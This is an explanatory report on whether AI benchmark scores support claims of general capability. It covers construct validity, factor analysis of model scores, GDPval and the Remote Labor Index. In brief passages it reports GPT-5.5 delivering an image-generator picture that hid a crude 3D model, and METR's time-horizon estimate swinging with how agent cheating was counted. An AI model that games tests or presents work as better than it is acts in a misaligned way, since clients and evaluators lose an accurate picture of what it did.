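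Claims of general capability are often vague. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes two attempts to make them more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues separate depth (how well a system does a given task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). High scores in mathematics and programming show depth in two subjects, but an evaluator needs other evidence to claim breadth.

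### Whether benchmarks measure what they are named after

Psychologists cannot observe traits such as personality directly, so they need evidence that a questionnaire measures what they say it does. They developed the idea of construct validity for this reason. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for similar evidence in papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024.

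| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The standard behind the 53.4% figure was loose, since even a suggestion that the design captured what users want could count as evidence. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

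Bean and colleagues show how a test that seems sound can lead to too broad a claim. Candidates take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, although a claim about mathematical ability would normally cover that skill.

Researchers can also use the scores themselves to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, and a benchmark of factual knowledge should rank them somewhat differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched those from other reasoning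 benchmarks.

A benchmark's scoring method sometimes affected how it ranked models more than its subject did. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). Those that used a language model as the grader tended to produce similar rankings. After the researchers controlled for this, benchmarks on the same subject produced rankings no more alike than benchmarks on different subjects.

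They also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to measure something other than bias. Models' accuracy on it followed their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly.

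The method does detect differences where they exist, since models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of whether they also refuse harmless ones. But Desai and colleagues did not adjust for overall ability, so reasoning and knowledge may be separate abilities that improve together as models get better. Either way, high scores on both reasoning and knowledge are weaker evidence of breadth than their separate names suggest.

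### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis is a way of finding out how many separate things a set of tests measures. In outline, it works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Find the weighted combination of columns that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. This is the first factor.
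4. Look for a second factor in what remains, and keep it only if it accounts for more than it would in a table of random numbers of the same size.

(Strictly, step 3 describes a close relative called principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper uses only the variation that the benchmarks share.)

If every pair of k benchmarks has correlation r, the first factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variance. For five benchmarks, that is 84% when r is 0.8 and 44% when r is 0.3.

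In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% among 19 language models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats its result both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

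Neither reading explains why the scores rise together. If children between 5 and 15 took an arithmetic test, those with bigger feet would score higher, because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling. Several things could work like age for language models. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, and models train on much of the same text.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how model size affects scores on 19 sets of puzzles from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared, and model size predicted nearly half of the differences in that factor. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from size alone, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

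Kearns then included size in the analysis and also rescaled the scores, because they level off near the top and bottom. Two large factors replaced the single dominant one. He attributes this to separating size from ability, but rescaling alone gave almost the same result. How general the ability looks can therefore depend on how the analyst treats the scores.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They chose to describe the scores using a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size and about 9% to who had submitted the model. Many entries were modified copies of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

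Contamination could also produce a general factor, but only if some models had been trained on more of the test material than others, across many tests. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found little sign of this among the 47 models it covered. Those models were from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### When two tests of validity disagree

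Companies increasingly report scores on benchmarks based on paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything that academic ones don't. It used a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them based on professional work or practical tasks with tools. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve, and some models were entered at several settings.

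The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, close to the 81% that the formula above gives. A model's release date predicted about half of the differences in the leading factor. Newer models may be better, so this is not necessarily a distortion.

Zhu first removed the effect of release date and tested whether the four work benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because only one factor did better than random data.

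He hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Their plain average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 80.8%, so reducing the eleven benchmarks to a single number lost useful information.

The two results are compatible. With only 96 entries, a second factor has to be large to stand out from random data, while much smaller differences can improve a prediction. But the predictive result is fragile, since it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although those were less accurate overall. The other three work benchmarks also stayed among the predictors, so the test doesn't show that work benchmarks as a group measure a distinct ability.

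Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later figure comes from four models, too few to support a trend.

Even a perfect general factor would show only that the same models lead on every test. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on an exam, and 2%, 4% and 6% on a set of freelance projects. The scores correlate perfectly, but all three models fail nearly every project. A claim of general capability needs evidence of how well a model performs on each kind of task, which correlations do not provide.

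### How much several passes prove

Suppose a competent system passes a certain kind of test 95% of the time and an imitator that relies on shortcuts passes 50% of the time. A pass is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as likely from the competent system. If the tests are independent, so that passing one makes the imitator no more likely to pass the next, the ratios multiply, and five passes are 1.9^5, or about 25, times as likely from the competent system.

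| Results | How the tests are related | Ratio favouring competence |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes | Independent | 25 to 1 |
| Five passes | 20% chance that all share a flaw | 3.8 to 1 |
| Five passes | All share one flaw | 1.9 to 1 |
| Four passes and one failure | Independent | 1.3 to 1 |

When all five tests share one flaw, an imitator that passes the first will pass the rest, so the last four add no evidence. Clever Hans's tests in arithmetic, reading and music shared a flaw, because in each one he could see somebody who knew the answer. The ratio falls further, to about 1.5, if the competent system can still fail any of the five.

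The second row assumes a 20% chance of a flaw that lets the imitator pass every test. Without the flaw, the imitator passes each test 37.5% of the time, which keeps its overall pass rate at 50%. More tests of the same kind could never raise the ratio above 5 to 1, because the imitator would pass them all at least 20% of the time, so the evaluator would do better to look for the flaw.

A single failure is strong evidence of imitation, because the imitator fails 50% of the time and a competent system only 5%. The conclusion also depends on the evaluator's starting opinion. An evaluator who initially thinks an imitator ten times as likely as a competent system should favour competence by 2.5 to 1 after five independent passes. If the tests share one flaw, the same evaluator should still think imitation about five times as likely as competence.

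Benchmarks with different names may share a source of questions, a scoring method or a grader, so another check helps most when its weakness is different from the existing ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores* first compared models' results on published questions and reworded ones. This missed models deliberately trained on the reworded questions, but comparing results with those on newly written questions caught them.

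### Professional tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests models on work that people do in their jobs. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and the professionals whose work it uses averaged 14 years' experience. In one task, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone, monitor and amplifier in the right place. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

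Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from about 10% to 35% in the year before GDPval's release in September 2025. Arora (2025), in *GDPval*, notes that the best model's win rate had reached 70.9% by December.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, and it later reported a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models but compares their work with that of other models, so its ranking does not show how often a model matches a professional. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, and two models from other companies were within 10 points of it, well inside the margin of error.

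The work's appearance may also have influenced the experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the work was plain text and 48% when it was a PowerPoint presentation. The tasks also differed by format, so appearance may not explain the whole gap.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as animated advertisements, product designs and architectural plans. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the professional's, and the majority decides. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the 240 projects private.

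| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, web apps |
| Best result in late 2025 | 70.9% | Under 5% |
| Later result against professionals | 83.0% (March 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The average of seven hours comes from the first version of the OpenAI paper, *GDPval* (2025). Length alone does not explain the gap between the results, which Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval tasks are mostly well defined and supply the necessary information, while many RLI projects require skilled use of design or video software. In late 2025, a single figure for how much professional work AI could do might have come from either benchmark, and the two figures differed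 by a factor of more than ten.

When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes better elicitation as well as better models. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. By July they had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with professional software and a second agent that criticised each draft. The early scores may therefore have understated what models could do. The 15.8% also has a margin of error of roughly five points either way because there are so few projects.

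The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an agent that opened and inspected the files. The researchers adjusted the agent to match human judgements of earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automatic judge can therefore be useful for comparing models even when it greatly overstates how much work they can do.

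One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had produced it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the model in the right software to see its flaws.

RLI results also raise doubts about using METR's time horizons as a general measure. In software, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but on RLI the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but failed at shorter jobs such as transcribing music. A long time horizon in software therefore does not imply a long one in other work.

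Even RLI leaves out much of what freelancers do, because it excludes projects that involve physical labour, direct interaction with a client, or results that take a long time to judge. Work for an employer can depend on all three.

### New questions, assisted work and transcripts

Held-out and newly written tests mainly guard against memorised answers. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k, a newly written arithmetic test, as on the original, GSM8K. That was good evidence of their ability in school arithmetic but little evidence of any other ability.

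Several newer held-out tests cover professional work. Artificial Analysis lists a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks, in which an answer gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. Outsiders cannot check the questions for faults, which is also true of companies' own private tests. An open mathematical problem avoids this difficulty because anyone can inspect both the problem and the proof.

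Another approach is to measure what people produce with a model's help. In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how long the work takes and how good it is. This includes the work of checking and correcting the model's output, which a benchmark leaves out. The GDPval results suggest that experts can save time and money by reviewing a model's drafts instead of working alone.

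If experts complete 60% of tasks alone and 75% with a model, the gain is evidence that the model is useful, which is a different claim from general capability. The model may have done the extra work itself or just reminded the experts of something they knew. The gain also depends on the users. A beginner may gain more from the same help than an expert but be less able to spot the model's mistakes.

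Evaluators can also check how a model got its score by reading transcripts of its work. This matters most for agents. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Reading transcripts can explain a suspicious success, but it covers only the tasks in the test. An outside evaluator also depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

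### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Some researchers take broad improvement as evidence of general capability. Krakauer recounts that Bubeck and colleagues did so for GPT-4, citing new tasks it had solved in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. François Chollet had argued earlier that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, and that skill does not imply a general capacity to reason. Krakauer himself thinks models have general intelligence in the strict statistical sense that their scores rise together.

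Breadth has become stronger evidence of general competence since GPT-4. The same models now write software, prove theorems and do professional work, and Transformer reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in nearly all of GDPval's job sectors. If developers trained each skill separately, they must have done so for a very wide range of work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can reliably check the result, as with a formal proof. An open-ended task, such as planning an advertising campaign, has no agreed right answer.

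A plausible reason for such a gap is that developers can train a model on millions of verifiable tasks by automatically rewarding correct results. For open-ended tasks they need judgements from people or another model, which are slower or less reliable. If this explanation is right, progress in mathematics and coding would be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

Factor analysis does little to settle this. Only one of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, GDPval, is scored by which of two pieces of work a judge prefers. Most of the others report accuracy, so the strong correlations largely show that models good at some tasks with checkable answers are also good at other such tasks.

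AI's success in mathematics but rate of only 15.8% on freelance projects seems to support Kapoor and colleagues, though not all of RLI's difficulty comes from open-endedness. Scale Labs analysed failures by earlier agents and found that 45.6% involved poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. A program could detect many missing or corrupt files, so developers could also train models to avoid these failures.

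RLI scores have also risen quickly, which suggests that AI systems are getting better at open-ended work. This does not show whether the gap between open-ended and verifiable tasks is closing, because scores on verifiable tasks have risen too and the two kinds of benchmark have no common scale. Ten extra points on RLI may represent more or less progress than ten extra points on a mathematics test.

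A fairer comparison would judge the same work both ways. This is possible in software, where automatic tests can check whether a change works and the project's maintainers can decide whether they would accept it. FrontierCode, a private benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, grades changes by whether a maintainer would accept them. If the share of models' changes that pass automatic tests grew faster than the share maintainers would accept, that would be direct evidence of a widening gap.
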